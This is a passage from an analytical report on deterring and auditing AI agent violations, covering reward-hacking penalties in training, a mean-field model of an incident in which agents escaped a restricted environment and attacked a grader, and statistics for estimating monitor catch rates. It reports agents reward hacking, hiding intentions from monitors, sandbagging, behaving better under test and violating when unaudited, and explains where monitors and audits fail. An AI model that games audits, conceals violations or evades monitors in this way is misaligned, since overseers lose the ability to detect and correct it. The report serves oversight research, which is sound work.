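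The deterrence threshold from the first section gives a simple explanation. In LeetCode, an undetected hack scores 3 points more than an honest failure and a caught hack scores 3 points less, so hacking has the higher average score only when the detection rate is below 50%. At 33%, a hack averaged about 1.5 points (0.67 × 3.5 − 0.33 × 2.5), compared with 0.5 for an honest failure. The Countdown-Code scores also give a threshold of 50%, well above its 28% audit rate.

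Li and colleagues succeeded with the same penalty and budget rule by changing which attempts they audited. Their training method compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts and only one, a hack, passes. The hack scores far above the average, so training reinforces it strongly. If 15 attempts pass, a hack among them gets only about a fifteenth as much reinforcement. The researchers therefore audited whole groups of attempts, starting with the problems where the fewest attempts had passed.

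This drove LeetCode hacking close to zero within about ten training steps in all three runs, using about half as many audits as the random designs. The audit rate still averaged 33%, but was close to 100% on the problems where hacking gained the most. An average detection rate below the threshold can therefore be enough to deter hacking if the provider knows where hacking gains the most.

When a caught hack received the score for an honest failure and no further penalty, auditing the low-passing groups worked no better than auditing random ones. This also fits the threshold, since an agent that risks only the gain from cheating benefits on average at any detection rate below 100%.

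A heavier penalty could compensate for rare audits, but it made the model less accurate. In Countdown-Code, the researchers tried a penalty of −5.94 on randomly audited hacks, which gave hacks the same average score as auditing everything with a penalty of −0.8. Hacking fell, but the trained models were 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than those from the targeted design. Models trained with a full audit stayed within about two points of the targeted design, so the accuracy loss came from how rarely and unevenly the large penalties were applied.

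Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested Becker's trade-off more directly. They trained a small language model to score well with an automated scorer that could be exploited. In random audits, they replaced that scorer's score with a better scorer's and added a fine for exploiting the difference. They varied the audit rate from 2% to 20% while keeping the expected fine constant. If only the expected fine mattered, the results would have been the same at every audit rate.

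Rare audits with huge fines barely improved the trained model's answers, and more frequent audits helped more. Judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 66.6% of the time with no audits, 67.2% with 2% audits, and 71.4% with 20% audits. Becker attributes results like this to offenders who like risk. Wang and colleagues give a more mechanical explanation, that a few huge fines make the training signal noisy.

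They also looked for evasion by auditing a model whenever two scorers disagreed by more than a fixed amount. Outputs just below that cut-off were 3.7% more common than expected, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The model may have begun to learn the rule, but the difference is small and could be due to chance. Unlike Li and colleagues, they found that random audits were about as effective per audit as targeted ones, so targeting is not always better.

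Both experiments assume that an audit detects any violation it covers. If the model can also get violations past the audit, training can reward them, as it did before the Hugging Face intrusion. Ghosh cites Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that a model trained too hard against a monitor of its reasoning learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. This resembles the concealment in Gans and Holden's model, but the agent doesn't have to plan it; it is enough for training to reward the cheating that the monitor misses.

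### What the agents in the July incident expected

In the Hugging Face intrusion, the expectation of an audit seems to have encouraged agents to break the rules. The agents had found a way to produce correct answers to their hacking tasks without solving them. According to *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026), they were not confident that the grader would accept those answers. Under the published description of the test, a judge would check how an agent had obtained its answer. Of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 were looking for access to the grader or information about it.

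A mean field game is a model of a large crowd in which each member responds to the crowd's overall behaviour and not to particular individuals. In Graber's version, attacking is attractive if an agent believes that the grader checks how it got its answer, and that an attack could change the record the grader reads. The agent weighs this against the perceived hazard, which covers its exposure to being detected. No agent attacks unless its belief in the check, π, exceeds

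$$\pi^{**} = \frac{\eta}{\eta + R}.$$

Here η is the perceived hazard, and R, which Graber writes as the sum of ψ and εaM̄, measures how far one attacker and the crowd together could alter the record. If R is 4 and the perceived hazard is 1, agents may attack once they are more than 20% confident that the grader checks. If R stays at 4 and the perceived hazard is 16, they need to be more than 80% confident. If the record is impossible to alter, R is zero and an attack is not worthwhile, however confident agents are that the grader checks.

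Agents are less likely to attempt the attack if they think someone will catch it, but more likely to attempt it if they expect the grader to look closely at their answers and think they can reach the grader's records. Because an audit can give agents a reason to interfere with it, protecting the records matters as much as the audit rate.

The agents were wrong about the grader OpenAI was running. It did not check their methods, and OpenAI reports that the attack did not improve their scores. In Graber's account, the gap between the real grader and the one the agents believed in explains why the attack was useless, but it could not have prevented the attack because the agents acted on their beliefs. By the same reasoning, a monitor that agents don't know about can catch them but can't deter them, and a warning can deter them for a time even if there is no monitor.

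Graber argues that deterrence erodes unless detection is sometimes real and visible. This could happen quickly. For example, an agent might see a 50% chance that there is no monitor and a 50% chance that there is one that publicly catches 20% of violations, which gives a perceived detection rate of 10%. If it then learns of ten violations that had no consequences, it should lower its estimate of the chance that a monitor exists to about 10%, and its perceived detection rate falls to about 2%. A shared message board could spread that information to hundreds of agents at once. One visible catch would reverse the drop, but a sanction that other agents never hear about would not.

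The formal model doesn't include learning, so the erosion argument goes beyond it. The model also covers only the several hundred agents that responded to discoveries posted on the board, not the dozen or so that made the discoveries, so it can't explain when the attack began. A provider trying to prevent such an attack might have done better to stop those few agents than to change what the whole crowd expected.

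Graber revised the model several times after earlier versions failed to match the record of the incident. That is a reasonable way to build a model, but it makes the model's fit to that incident weak evidence that it would predict another one. The published timeline shows when each agent read the board, posted and attacked, but not how likely each agent thought it was to be caught, which a deterrence policy would try to change.

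### Whether present agents weigh penalties at all

Some of the evidence suggests that AI agents don't make the calculations attributed to them so far. The language-model merchants described earlier lied far more than a calculating merchant would have. In Ghosh's experiment, 16 of the 55 cheats in the initial runs appeared in the agent's first attempt at the program, before it had run any tests. When Ghosh asked for final reports, the agents admitted the special case in all 55, which would be an odd choice for an agent worried about being caught.

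The July agents' behavior is harder to reconcile with the objection. They read the published rules, worked out what a grader would probably check and went to great lengths to deal with it. Agents can therefore act on a belief about checking, at least when their score depends on it, but this doesn't show that a fine or a threat of deactivation would have stopped them. The stated-probability experiment comes closest to testing that, and its results could reflect a response to risk, a response to a reminder, or some mixture that differs between models.

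The objection is therefore fairly strong for a threat in a prompt. A scheme that gives an agent a deposit and expects it to compare pS with g relies on behaviour that none of these experiments has isolated. Stating the rule plainly should come first, since it takes almost no effort and worked better in Ghosh's tasks than any mention of a reviewer.

The objection is much weaker for penalties in training, where the actual detection rate shapes behaviour even if the model can't represent it. The 50% threshold in Li and colleagues' experiment correctly separated what random audits could and couldn't do, although no agent had to calculate it. But those penalties only change future versions of a model, not a copy that is already running and has found a new way to break a rule.

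The objection also does not apply to a fine on the owner or developer, who can calculate. Such a fine works by influencing the owner's decisions about which model to use, what instructions to give it and which systems to let it reach. The relevant detection rate is therefore the one the owner perceives. An owner has reasons to conceal violations and often controls the logs, so Gans and Holden's condition that evidence must survive applies to owners too.

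## Estimating a catch rate with planted violations

Whoever sets the sanction needs to know the actual chance of being caught, even though agents and owners may act on mistaken beliefs about it. The catch rate is the hardest part of that chance to measure, because a company can't count the violations that nobody noticed. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI has admitted it cannot yet confidently measure how often its monitoring misses misbehaviour in open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests.

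Planted violations avoid this problem. Testers stage the violations themselves, so they know which trajectories contain one before the monitor reads any of them.

### The steps of a test

1. The testers write down what counts as a violation. The definition should not depend on the monitor's own criteria, or the test will miss whatever the monitor misses.
2. They have agents commit violations in the course of ordinary work, and check that each violation really happened.
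3. They mix these trajectories with innocent ones from the same kinds of work, so that the monitor can't pick out the violations by subject or length.
4. They run the monitor without telling it which trajectories are staged, or how many. They choose its cut-off beforehand, using other trajectories.
5. They report the catch rate and the false alarm rate, each with an interval of true values that are compatible with the result.

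METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes a small test along these lines. Each agent had a main task, such as a programming exercise, and a secret side task, such as installing a package with a known security hole. METR used six main tasks and nine side tasks. A second model, the monitor, knew only the main task. It read each transcript and gave it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. METR set the cut-off so that the monitor flagged 5% of the runs that had no side task.

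When GPT-5 was the agent, monitors caught an average of 52% of the completed side tasks when they saw only its messages and actions, and 80% when they could also read its reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the averages were 72% and 78%. The difference may be smaller because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning. These averages include monitors of very different ability, so a company using the strongest available monitor could expect to catch a higher share of the same agents' side tasks.

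METR's main measure is the share of runs in which the agent completes its side task without being flagged. That share depends on the agent's competence as well as the monitor's. If an agent completes half of its side tasks and the monitor flags half of those, only 25% of runs end in an unnoticed violation, but the catch rate is 50%. The catch rate is the relevant figure for deterrence, because an agent that fails to commit a violation gains nothing.

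METR has corrected the GPT-5 figures twice. Before the latest correction, in July 2026, it reported catch rates of 30% without the reasoning and 88% with it. The correction reduced the difference from 58 percentage points to 28. Confidence intervals do not account for such mistakes, which is a good reason for testers to publish their data and code.

### How many planted violations are enough

If a monitor has catch rate r and each trial is independent, the chance that it catches all n planted violations is rⁿ. A monitor with a catch rate of 95% would catch 59 in a row only 4.9% of the time. Testers who see 59 catches and no misses can therefore state with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 95%. That 95% is a lower bound, a value that the true rate exceeds with stated confidence. For a test with no misses, the lower bound is

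$$r_L = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

The number of trials rises steeply as the claim approaches perfection.

| Catch rate to establish with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |
| Above 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answers. After n trials with no misses, the miss rate is at most about 3/n, so 300 trials give a limit of about 1%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

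When the monitor misses some violations, testers can use the exact binomial bound. They look for the catch rate at which a result this good or better would happen only 5% of the time. With m misses in n trials, the lower bound is the value of r that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{n}{i}(1-r)^i\,r^{\,n-i} = 0.05.$$

If a monitor catches 90 of 100 planted violations, the exact lower bound on its catch rate is about 84%. The bound is called "exact" because its formula uses the binomial distribution itself rather than a bell-curve approximation, which works badly when there are few misses.

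The testers must choose the number of trials in advance. Suppose they plan 299 trials, see one miss, and extend the test to 473 trials, hoping for no more misses. A monitor whose true catch rate is only 99% could then pass with either no misses in 299 trials or one miss in 473, and would do so about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

The number of tests a sanction needs depends on its deterrence threshold. If an agent keeps a gain of 10 and faces a sanction of 20, the threshold is 50%, and five catches in a row are enough to show that the catch rate exceeds it. If the sanction is 11, the threshold is 91%, and it takes 32 catches in a row. These are minimums, because the detection rate also depends on coverage, confirmation and attribution. Even so, a scheme that works with a modest catch rate takes far fewer tests to verify than one that needs 99.9%.

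The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, but it requires more runs. The hypothetical monitor described earlier needed a false alarm rate of about 0.009% to keep its reviewers' workload manageable. Showing that a monitor meets that standard would take about 33,000 innocent runs with no false alarms. METR chose a 5% rate partly because a lower one would have required many more innocent runs. Even at 5%, only about six of its 120 innocent runs determined the cut-off. When METR accounted for this uncertainty, some of its intervals widened to about 50 percentage points, from at most about 10 when it treated the cut-off as fixed.

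### Why variants of one scenario count for less

The table assumes independent trials, and a test with 300 planted violations may contain far fewer than 300 of them. Testers might write 20 scenarios and make 15 versions of each by changing the names, file types and wording. If the monitor either catches every version of a scenario or misses every version, the test contains only 20 independent trials. A perfect score then gives a lower bound of 86% on the catch rate instead of 99%.

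Usually the versions are only partly alike. If results within a scenario have a correlation of ρ and each scenario has m versions, a common approximation for the number of effective trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With 300 trials, 15 versions of each scenario and a correlation of 0.5 between versions, the effective number of trials is about 37 and the lower bound on the catch rate is 92%. Testers estimate the correlation from how misses cluster in particular scenarios, so they can't estimate it from a test with no misses. The cautious choice in that case is to count each scenario as a single trial.

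Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and then trained them not to confess when asked. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made up to ten guesses, succeeding if any of them described the hidden behaviour. It succeeded about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and more than half of the time with the best tools, which used another model to write a wide range of prompts.

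The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for 896 runs per set. If those runs were independent, the 37% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. But the 56 models combine only 14 behaviours with four training methods. If the investigator always found some behaviours and never found others, the margin for a new set of behaviours would be about 25 points. The real margin is somewhere in between, because the training method also made a substantial difference. METR's intervals have a similar weakness because they do not account for the choice of its nine side tasks.

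AuditBench's success rate is also not a catch rate, because the investigator questions a model to find a tendency, whereas a monitor examines what an agent has already done. An investigation like this could help a company decide whether to withdraw a model after an alert. It would be a poor basis for a fine, because every model in the benchmark has a hidden tendency and the investigator can make up to nine wrong guesses without penalty.

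Some tools reliably brought out evidence of the hidden behaviour when the researchers tested them separately, but did little to raise the investigator's success rate. The investigator used them too rarely or did not recognise what their output meant. This result does carry over to monitoring, where a monitor's catch rate can look much better than the share of violations that reviewers go on to confirm.

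### How the mix of cases decides the answer

Which violations are planted can matter more than how many. If a monitor catches 99.9% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, its measured catch rate depends on the mix of easy and hard cases planted.

| Share of hard cases in the test | Overall catch rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 97% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 100% | 50% |

The monitor is the same in every row. A sanction with a threshold of 91% would seem safe to a tester who used the first mix and hopeless to one who used the second. More trials would not settle the disagreement. If a tester planted 10,000 violations, 5% of them hard, the margin of error would shrink to about 0.3 percentage points, but the estimate would still be more than 22 points too high for agents whose violations were half hard and half easy.

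Reporting the rates for easy and hard cases separately solves part of the problem, since anyone can then recalculate the average for a different mix. This works only if the test includes enough hard cases. If 5% of 299 planted violations are hard, the test has only about 15 hard cases. If the monitor catches eight of them, the true rate for hard cases could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 79%. Testers should also decide which cases are hard before they see the results, using features such as how many actions the violation takes. Otherwise they may call a case hard because the monitor missed it.

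The right mix of planted violations depends on what agents would do once the sanction is in place, and past violations are an unreliable guide to that. If agents can choose freely between easy and hard violations with the same gain, the safest estimate of this monitor's catch rate is 50%.

Real monitors show differences of this kind. In METR's test, GPT-5 as the monitor caught nearly every long, conspicuous side task. Most of its failures came when the agent could do nearly all the work in its private reasoning and only had to write a short answer to a file. METR questions whether it is fair to expect a monitor to catch some of these. In AuditBench, the investigator reliably noticed flattery, which appeared in almost every reply, but often missed a model that gave relentlessly positive feedback only to Anthropic's researchers. A tool that reads a model's internal activity raised the success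 rate from 0% to 88% for one version of the models that opposed AI regulation. An average over such results depends heavily on which behaviours the testers included.

### Violations that agents choose to commit

METR's agents pursued a side task because they were instructed to. Testers can instead put an agent in a situation that tempts it and let it choose what to do. Any violations are then the agent's own, but the testers no longer control how many there are, and it can be hard to tell which ones are real.

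OpenAI's evaluations include tests of this type. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released part of a collection that measures whether a monitor can work out what a model did, mainly from its written reasoning. Some of the tests alter a prompt and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. In others, the monitor must determine how the model reached its answer or whether the result has a particular property. One test uses impossible coding tasks, which give the model a reason to cheat.

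The score they use, g-mean², is the catch rate multiplied by the share of innocent cases that the monitor correctly clears, so a monitor can't score well by flagging everything. But a monitor that catches 90% of violations with a 1% false alarm rate scores 0.89, and so does one that catches 99% with a 10% false alarm rate. The second raises ten times as many false alarms, so anyone setting a sanction needs to know the two rates separately.

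Guan and colleagues also found that chance could make violations appear where none had occurred. In the tests that alter a prompt, they sampled each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. If the model gave the target answer more often with the change, they attributed the difference to the change. But when the change has no real effect, chance alone produces such a difference in about half of the problems.

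In one test for sandbagging, the model was hardly sandbagging late in training, but the researchers were counting the monitor's failures to flag ordinary wrong answers as misses. This made the monitor seem to get worse at detecting sandbagging. The researchers now use 18 of the 30 samples to decide whether the change had an effect and the other 12 to score the monitor. Under this rule, too few problems qualify in the later part of training, so they report no score for that part.

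The same error can affect any planted test that skips the check in step 2. If one in ten supposed violations did not take place, a perfect monitor would score 90%.

For the tests that do not alter a prompt, Guan and colleagues do not report a score when there are fewer than three violations. That minimum is very low for a claim about deterrence, because even if a monitor catches all three, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its catch rate is only 37%.

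A simpler approach is to assess an agent's reasoning without planting a violation. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model rate whether a person could follow another model's reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored highly. They offer the method as a complement to tests with deliberately evasive models, because an agent that normally explains itself clearly might stop doing so when it has something to hide.

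### Replaying a known incident

Monitors in everyday use have also caught real misconduct. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored them. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, the monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

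That is better evidence of usefulness than any staged test, but we can't calculate a catch rate without also knowing the number of misses. The process also makes it hard to compare companies, because each could withdraw without public notice and remove private information about itself, and METR tried not to invite safety comparisons.

A company can also test its monitors by replaying a real violation. OpenAI ran the recorded activity from July's Hugging Face intrusion through its newer monitors, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their closed environment. In the real incident, the agents did not break into Hugging Face until more than 30 hours after that, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI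 publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The replay shows that the records contained enough evidence for a monitor to flag the incident early. OpenAI can also repeat the test whenever it changes its monitors, since a new version that misses this incident is worse than the old one in at least one respect.

OpenAI's replay provides very little information about the catch rate. OpenAI chose the best-known incident in its history and expanded its monitoring in response to it. Even if it had picked one violation at random and tested a monitor that had never been adjusted to it, a single success would give a lower bound of 5%. Diario TI adds that the replay is the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check.

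The intrusion was also easier to notice than most violations because so many agents took part. A monitor with only a 1% chance of flagging any one agent has a 95% chance of flagging at least one of 300, if those chances are independent.

OpenAI believes the warning would have given its responders time to stop the agents. That is plausible, given the 30 hours, but it assumes someone would have acted on the alert. In June, staff investigated a real alert about the same test and let the test continue. Replaying one incident also can't measure how many false alarms staff would have to handle, and the recorded agents can't change their behaviour in response to the new monitors.

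Replaying many cases would help, and OpenAI did this on a small scale, using past cases from internal use to test a monitor of long-running agents. The monitor caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than the company had caught before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low in severity. The company also uses simulated attacks and artificial transcripts for its wider monitoring system. Diario TI reports that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on two related models, but that OpenAI attributes part of the advantage to tuning the monitoring instructions for Sol. A fairer test would set some incidents aside before anyone improved the monitors and use them only once, at the end.

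### Whether staged violations resemble real ones

Every planted test relies on the staged violations being about as hard to catch as real ones, and there is good reason to doubt that they are. Few of METR's agents hid their side tasks in a sophisticated way, and many behaved very suspiciously. METR had not trained them to do the main and side tasks together or made much effort to elicit their best attempts at concealment. It had not done much to improve the monitors' instructions either, so the measured catch rates could be too high or too low. A determined agent would probably still be harder to catch than METR's figures suggest.

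The figures may also go out of date quickly. More capable agents in METR's test were better at finishing side tasks unnoticed, while more capable monitors were better at catching them. A catch rate measured with last year's agents could therefore overstate the rate for this year's agents unless the monitor has also improved.

AI systems also typically know when they are being tested and behave better as a result, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February. One of the models in the audit experiment described earlier behaved better when its prompt openly called the situation an evaluation. Recognising a test can make a monitor look better than it is when the agent has a choice, but matters less when the testers have ordered the agent to commit a violation.

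Suppose 100 agents would all break a rule in real work. The monitor catches 90% of the 60 careless agents and 30% of the 40 careful ones, so the real catch rate is 66%. If the careful agents also recognise tests and behave well in them, only the careless ones commit violations during the test, and the measured catch rate is 90%.

Recognising a test does not always improve a model's behaviour. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the company. Its experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on the purpose a model infers for the test. For example, a model that takes a scenario for a hacking exercise may take actions it would avoid in real work. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful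 for ranking them, but setting a penalty requires the rate itself.

These findings concern how often agents misbehave, and the problem affects catch rates less. METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations when it judged whether agents would attempt harmful acts. A planted test supplies the violation and measures only whether the monitor notices it. The agent's reason for copying a file can be unrealistic, as long as the copying and the attempt to hide it look the way they would in a real case. But the monitor may also react to signs of staging, much as some monitors mistook the real Mythos 5 attack for a simulation.

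Staged violations can establish a lower bound on the catch rate even if they don't resemble typical real ones, as long as they are at least as hard to catch. Testers can have skilled people, or models trained for the task, hide the violations, and can tell them how the monitor works. If the monitor still catches 90% of their attempts, it should do at least as well against agents that are worse at hiding the same kinds of violation. When METR, an outside group, tested part of Anthropic's monitoring, it found new weaknesses but concluded that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

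The bound from this approach may be far below the real catch rate, which would lead whoever sets the sanction to choose a larger penalty than necessary. The bound also depends on the assumption that no real agent hides violations better than the testers did. The test can't confirm that assumption, and it becomes harder to defend as agents improve.

More realistic tests would reduce the dependence on that judgement, but METR is unsure whether sufficiently realistic simulations are feasible. OpenAI warns that settings that convinced one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. Testers could instead take a record of real work and alter only the steps that make up the violation, without having to deceive an agent. They would then have to keep the rest of the record consistent with the altered steps, or the monitor might flag the inconsistency rather than the violation.

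With any method, testers can plant only the kinds of violation they have thought of. Before May 2026, few would have written a scenario in which agents used an internal software service as a message board.

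## Estimating missed violations from live traffic

A random audit of real work can turn up kinds of violation that no tester thought to plant, and it doesn't depend on staged cases resembling real ones. But nobody knows how many violations real traffic contains.

A monitor whose flags lead to 400 confirmed violations may have caught 80% of 500 violations or 10% of 4,000. Buechel and Muehlheusser, in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, describe the same problem wherever someone delegates monitoring and sees only the detections. Lax monitoring of widespread misbehaviour can produce the same statistics as strict monitoring of rare misbehaviour, so the total has to be estimated.

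### Random audits of unflagged traffic

Suppose agents complete 1,000,000 trajectories. The monitor flags 2,000 of them, and reviewers confirm 400 of those as violations. The provider then picks 5% of the other 998,000 trajectories at random, and auditors read all 49,900 closely. They find four violations. Each audited trajectory stands for 20 unflagged ones, so the monitor probably missed about 80 violations, and its estimated catch rate is

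$$\frac{400}{400+80} = 83\%.$$

Although the audit is large, the estimate depends on only four findings. If the provider repeated the audit many times, the average number of findings could plausibly be from 1.1 to 10.2 (a 95% interval). The monitor may therefore have missed between 22 and 205 violations, which puts its catch rate between about 66% and 95%. This range shows that the catch rate exceeds a deterrence threshold of 50%, but not whether it exceeds one of 91%.

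An audit that found no missed violations would be only limited evidence of a high catch rate. If the monitor missed M violations and the provider audits a share f of the unflagged traffic, the chance that the audit includes none of them is about (1 − f)<sup>M</sup>. With a 5% audit, this chance stays above 5% until M reaches 59, so finding none cannot rule out as many as 58 missed violations, and the lower bound on the catch rate is only 87%.

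To support a claim of 99%, the provider would have to rule out five or more missed violations. It would need to audit about 45% of the unflagged traffic, or 450,000 trajectories, and find no violations. At ten minutes per trajectory, this would take about 37 people a year, compared with four people for the 5% audit. A planted test can support the same claim if the monitor catches all 299 planted violations. It needs far fewer cases because each one tests the monitor, while nearly all the trajectories in a random audit are innocent and provide little information about the catch rate.

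Catch rates for different kinds of violation are even harder to estimate. Suppose 390 of the 400 confirmed violations were faked test results and ten were hidden transfers of data. Suppose also that three of the four violations the auditors found were transfers. The estimated catch rate would be 95% for faked results and 14% for transfers, with an interval of about 5% to 45% for transfers. An audit large enough to measure the overall rate may still be too small to measure the rate for the most harmful violations.

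OpenAI's random 5% sample of the traffic that its probes pass can support this kind of estimate, with an AI reviewer as the auditor. Anthropic's search of its old transcripts is unsuitable because it closely examined only the transcripts that passed a filter, so the rest had no chance of selection.

### When auditors make mistakes

The estimate of 80 missed violations assumes that the auditors recognise every violation they read. If they recognise only 80%, the four they found represent five in the sample. The estimate then rises to 100 missed violations, and the estimated catch rate falls from 83% to 80%.

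This calculation assumes that reviewers recognised every real violation the monitor flagged. If they recognised only 80% of those too, the monitor flagged 500 real violations, not 400, and its catch rate is 500/600, or 83% again, because the two errors cancel. But reviewers would have confirmed only 400 of the 600 violations, or 67%, and an agent can be punished only for confirmed violations.

False findings can distort the estimate more, because innocent trajectories are so common. If auditors wrongly report one innocent trajectory in 10,000, they add about five false violations to the four real ones. The estimate then rises to 180 missed violations, and the apparent catch rate falls to 69%. A second team can fairly easily prevent this by rechecking the nine reported cases, whereas finding violations that the auditors missed would require rereading the other 49,891 trajectories.

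The provider can estimate how many violations auditors miss by planting some among the trajectories they read. The planted violations should be rare because of the low-prevalence effect. In this example, auditors read more than 12,000 trajectories for each violation they find. Dividing by 80% also assumes that auditors recognise real violations as well as planted ones. If neither the monitor nor the auditors can recognise some kind of violation, the correction leaves it out.

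Tax audits give some idea of how much a careful review can miss. The US Internal Revenue Service's methods paper *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016* describes a check on random audits from 1976. The auditors had worked without the documents that employers and other third parties file about a taxpayer's income. When the agency later compared those documents with the audits, it found another $2.28 of unreported income for every dollar the auditors had found, so they had detected only about 30% of the unreported income that appeared in the documents.

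An auditor of AI agents may do better than a tax auditor, because a trajectory records what the agent did, whereas a tax return leaves out the income the taxpayer wants to hide. The same check is still worth making. A provider could compare a sample of its audits with network logs that the auditors did not have, and count the violations that appear only in the logs.

### Auditing risky traffic more often

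A provider usually has some idea of where the misses are. They may be more common among trajectories that scored just below the monitor's cut-off, or on tasks that an agent can't finish honestly. The provider can find more violations for the same effort by auditing that traffic more heavily, but then has to correct for the uneven sampling.

The correction gives each finding a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. If πᵢ is the chance that trajectory i had of being in the audit, the estimated number of missed violations is

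$$\hat{M} = \sum_{\text{violations found}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}.$$

Suppose the provider classifies 20,000 of the 998,000 unflagged trajectories as risky and audits half of them, along with 4% of the rest. That makes 49,120 audits, slightly fewer than before. Each violation found in the risky group counts as two, and each one found among the rest counts as 25. If auditors find 30 violations in the risky group and one among the rest, the estimate is 60 + 25, or 85 missed violations, and the catch rate is 82%. Without the weights, 31 violations in 49,120 audits would give an estimate of 630 missed violations and a catch rate of 39%.

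This design makes the estimate more precise. If 60 of 80 missed violations are in the risky group, the estimate of 80 has a standard error of 23, compared with 39 when every trajectory has the same 5% chance of being audited. If the provider judged the risk badly, and missed violations are no more common in the "risky" group than elsewhere, the standard error rises only to 43. A mistaken guess about risk therefore does little harm, as long as the provider still audits a reasonable share of the other traffic. If it audited only 0.1% of that traffic, a single missed violation found there would add 1,000 to the estimate.

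Tax authorities use the same approach. The first round of the IRS's National Research Program randomly selected about 46,000 returns, oversampling high-income ones, according to Accounting Today's *National Research Program Provides Tax Gap Measure*. Erard and Ho (2002), in *Developing an Econometric Model for Measuring Tax Noncompliance Using Operational Audit Data*, note that estimating unpaid tax from random audits is straightforward if one ignores what the auditors missed, because one only has to apply the sampling weights to what they found.

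*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) adds a prediction model to this method. An AI model first estimates how likely each trajectory is to contain a violation, including the ones nobody audits. The audit then corrects those predictions. With ŷᵢ for the prediction and yᵢ for the auditor's finding (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise), the standard form of the estimate is

$$\hat{M} = \sum_{\text{all}} \hat{y}_i + \sum_{\text{audited}} \frac{y_i-\hat{y}_i}{\pi_i}.$$

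In the 5% audit, suppose the model's predictions add up to 50 missed violations, including 2.5 in the audited sample. The auditors find four, which is 1.5 more than predicted. Multiplying 1.5 by 20 gives a correction of 30, so the estimate is 80. If a much worse model had predicted 500 violations, with 25 in the sample, the correction would be −420 and the estimate would still be 80. In a real audit, the sample's share of the predictions would vary by chance, so a bad model would make the estimate noisier, but not systematically too high or too low.

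This protection holds only if the provider fixes each trajectory's chance of selection before drawing the sample and gives every trajectory a nonzero chance. The model must also make its prediction for a trajectory without having trained on that trajectory's audit result. The provider can use the results of a small pilot audit to set the selection rates for a second group of trajectories. But if an auditor opens whatever looks interesting, the chances of selection are unknown and the weights are meaningless.

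The paper recommends random human audits as the default when there is a budget for them, and a panel of AI judges as a cross-check. Human auditors make mistakes, but the evaluator controls the random sampling, whereas an estimate from AI judges alone depends on assumptions about how the judges' errors are related.

### When agents can tell which runs are audited

An agent that knows in advance which runs the provider will audit does more than escape punishment. It also distorts the estimated violation rate, and Zhu and colleagues calculate by how much. Let e be the share of episodes (complete runs) that the provider audits, m₀ the violation rate in unaudited episodes and m₁ the rate in audited ones. The true overall rate is em₁ + (1 − e)m₀, but the audit measures only m₁, so the estimate is too low by

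$$(1-e)(m_0-m_1).$$

In a simulation of the worst case, the agent knows which episodes the provider will audit. With a 20% audit rate, it attempted a violation in 79.2% of 500 episodes, but in none of the audited ones. The estimated violation rate was therefore 0.0%, with a 95% upper bound of 6.1%. An auditor who made no mistakes in reading the selected transcripts would have got the same result.

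The gap was much smaller with a real model. In the experiment with GPT-4.1 mini described earlier, the model attempted violations in 22.1% of episodes without an audit notice and 14.6% with one. At a 20% audit rate, the true overall rate would be 20.6% and the estimate 14.6%, so the estimate would be about 30% too low.

That is a substantial error, but the model had a planted instruction to hold back. In a separate test without that instruction, on the 136 cases where the model was most vulnerable, it also attempted fewer violations with the notice (76%) than without it (83%). That difference could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons the researchers made.

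Zhu and colleagues then ran 4,000 live episodes with the notice and audited 776 of them. The upper bound on the violation rate was 19.0%, but the actual rate was 20.5%. When they repeated the schedule with hidden audits, the bound stayed above the actual rate throughout. They chose this form of the analysis after the run, and their preregistered comparison gave a weaker result at its main cut-off of 3,000 episodes.

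Raising the audit rate does not solve the problem. Going from 5% to 20% would reduce the error in the GPT-4.1 mini example only from 7.1 to 6.0 percentage points, but it would halve the margin of error. Because the interval would narrow faster than the estimate approached the true rate, the upper bound would fail sooner. Zhu and colleagues calculate that it would begin to fail after about 1,600 episodes at a 20% audit rate, compared with 4,900 at 5%. If an agent violates whenever it is safe to do so, the provider would have to audit 99% of episodes to reduce the error to one percentage point.

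The audit of the million trajectories avoids this problem because the provider draws the sample after the agents have finished. The estimate stays valid even if an agent knows the audit rate and which of its past runs the provider audited, as long as it can't predict the next selection. A provider can therefore announce how often it audits, which may be necessary for deterrence.

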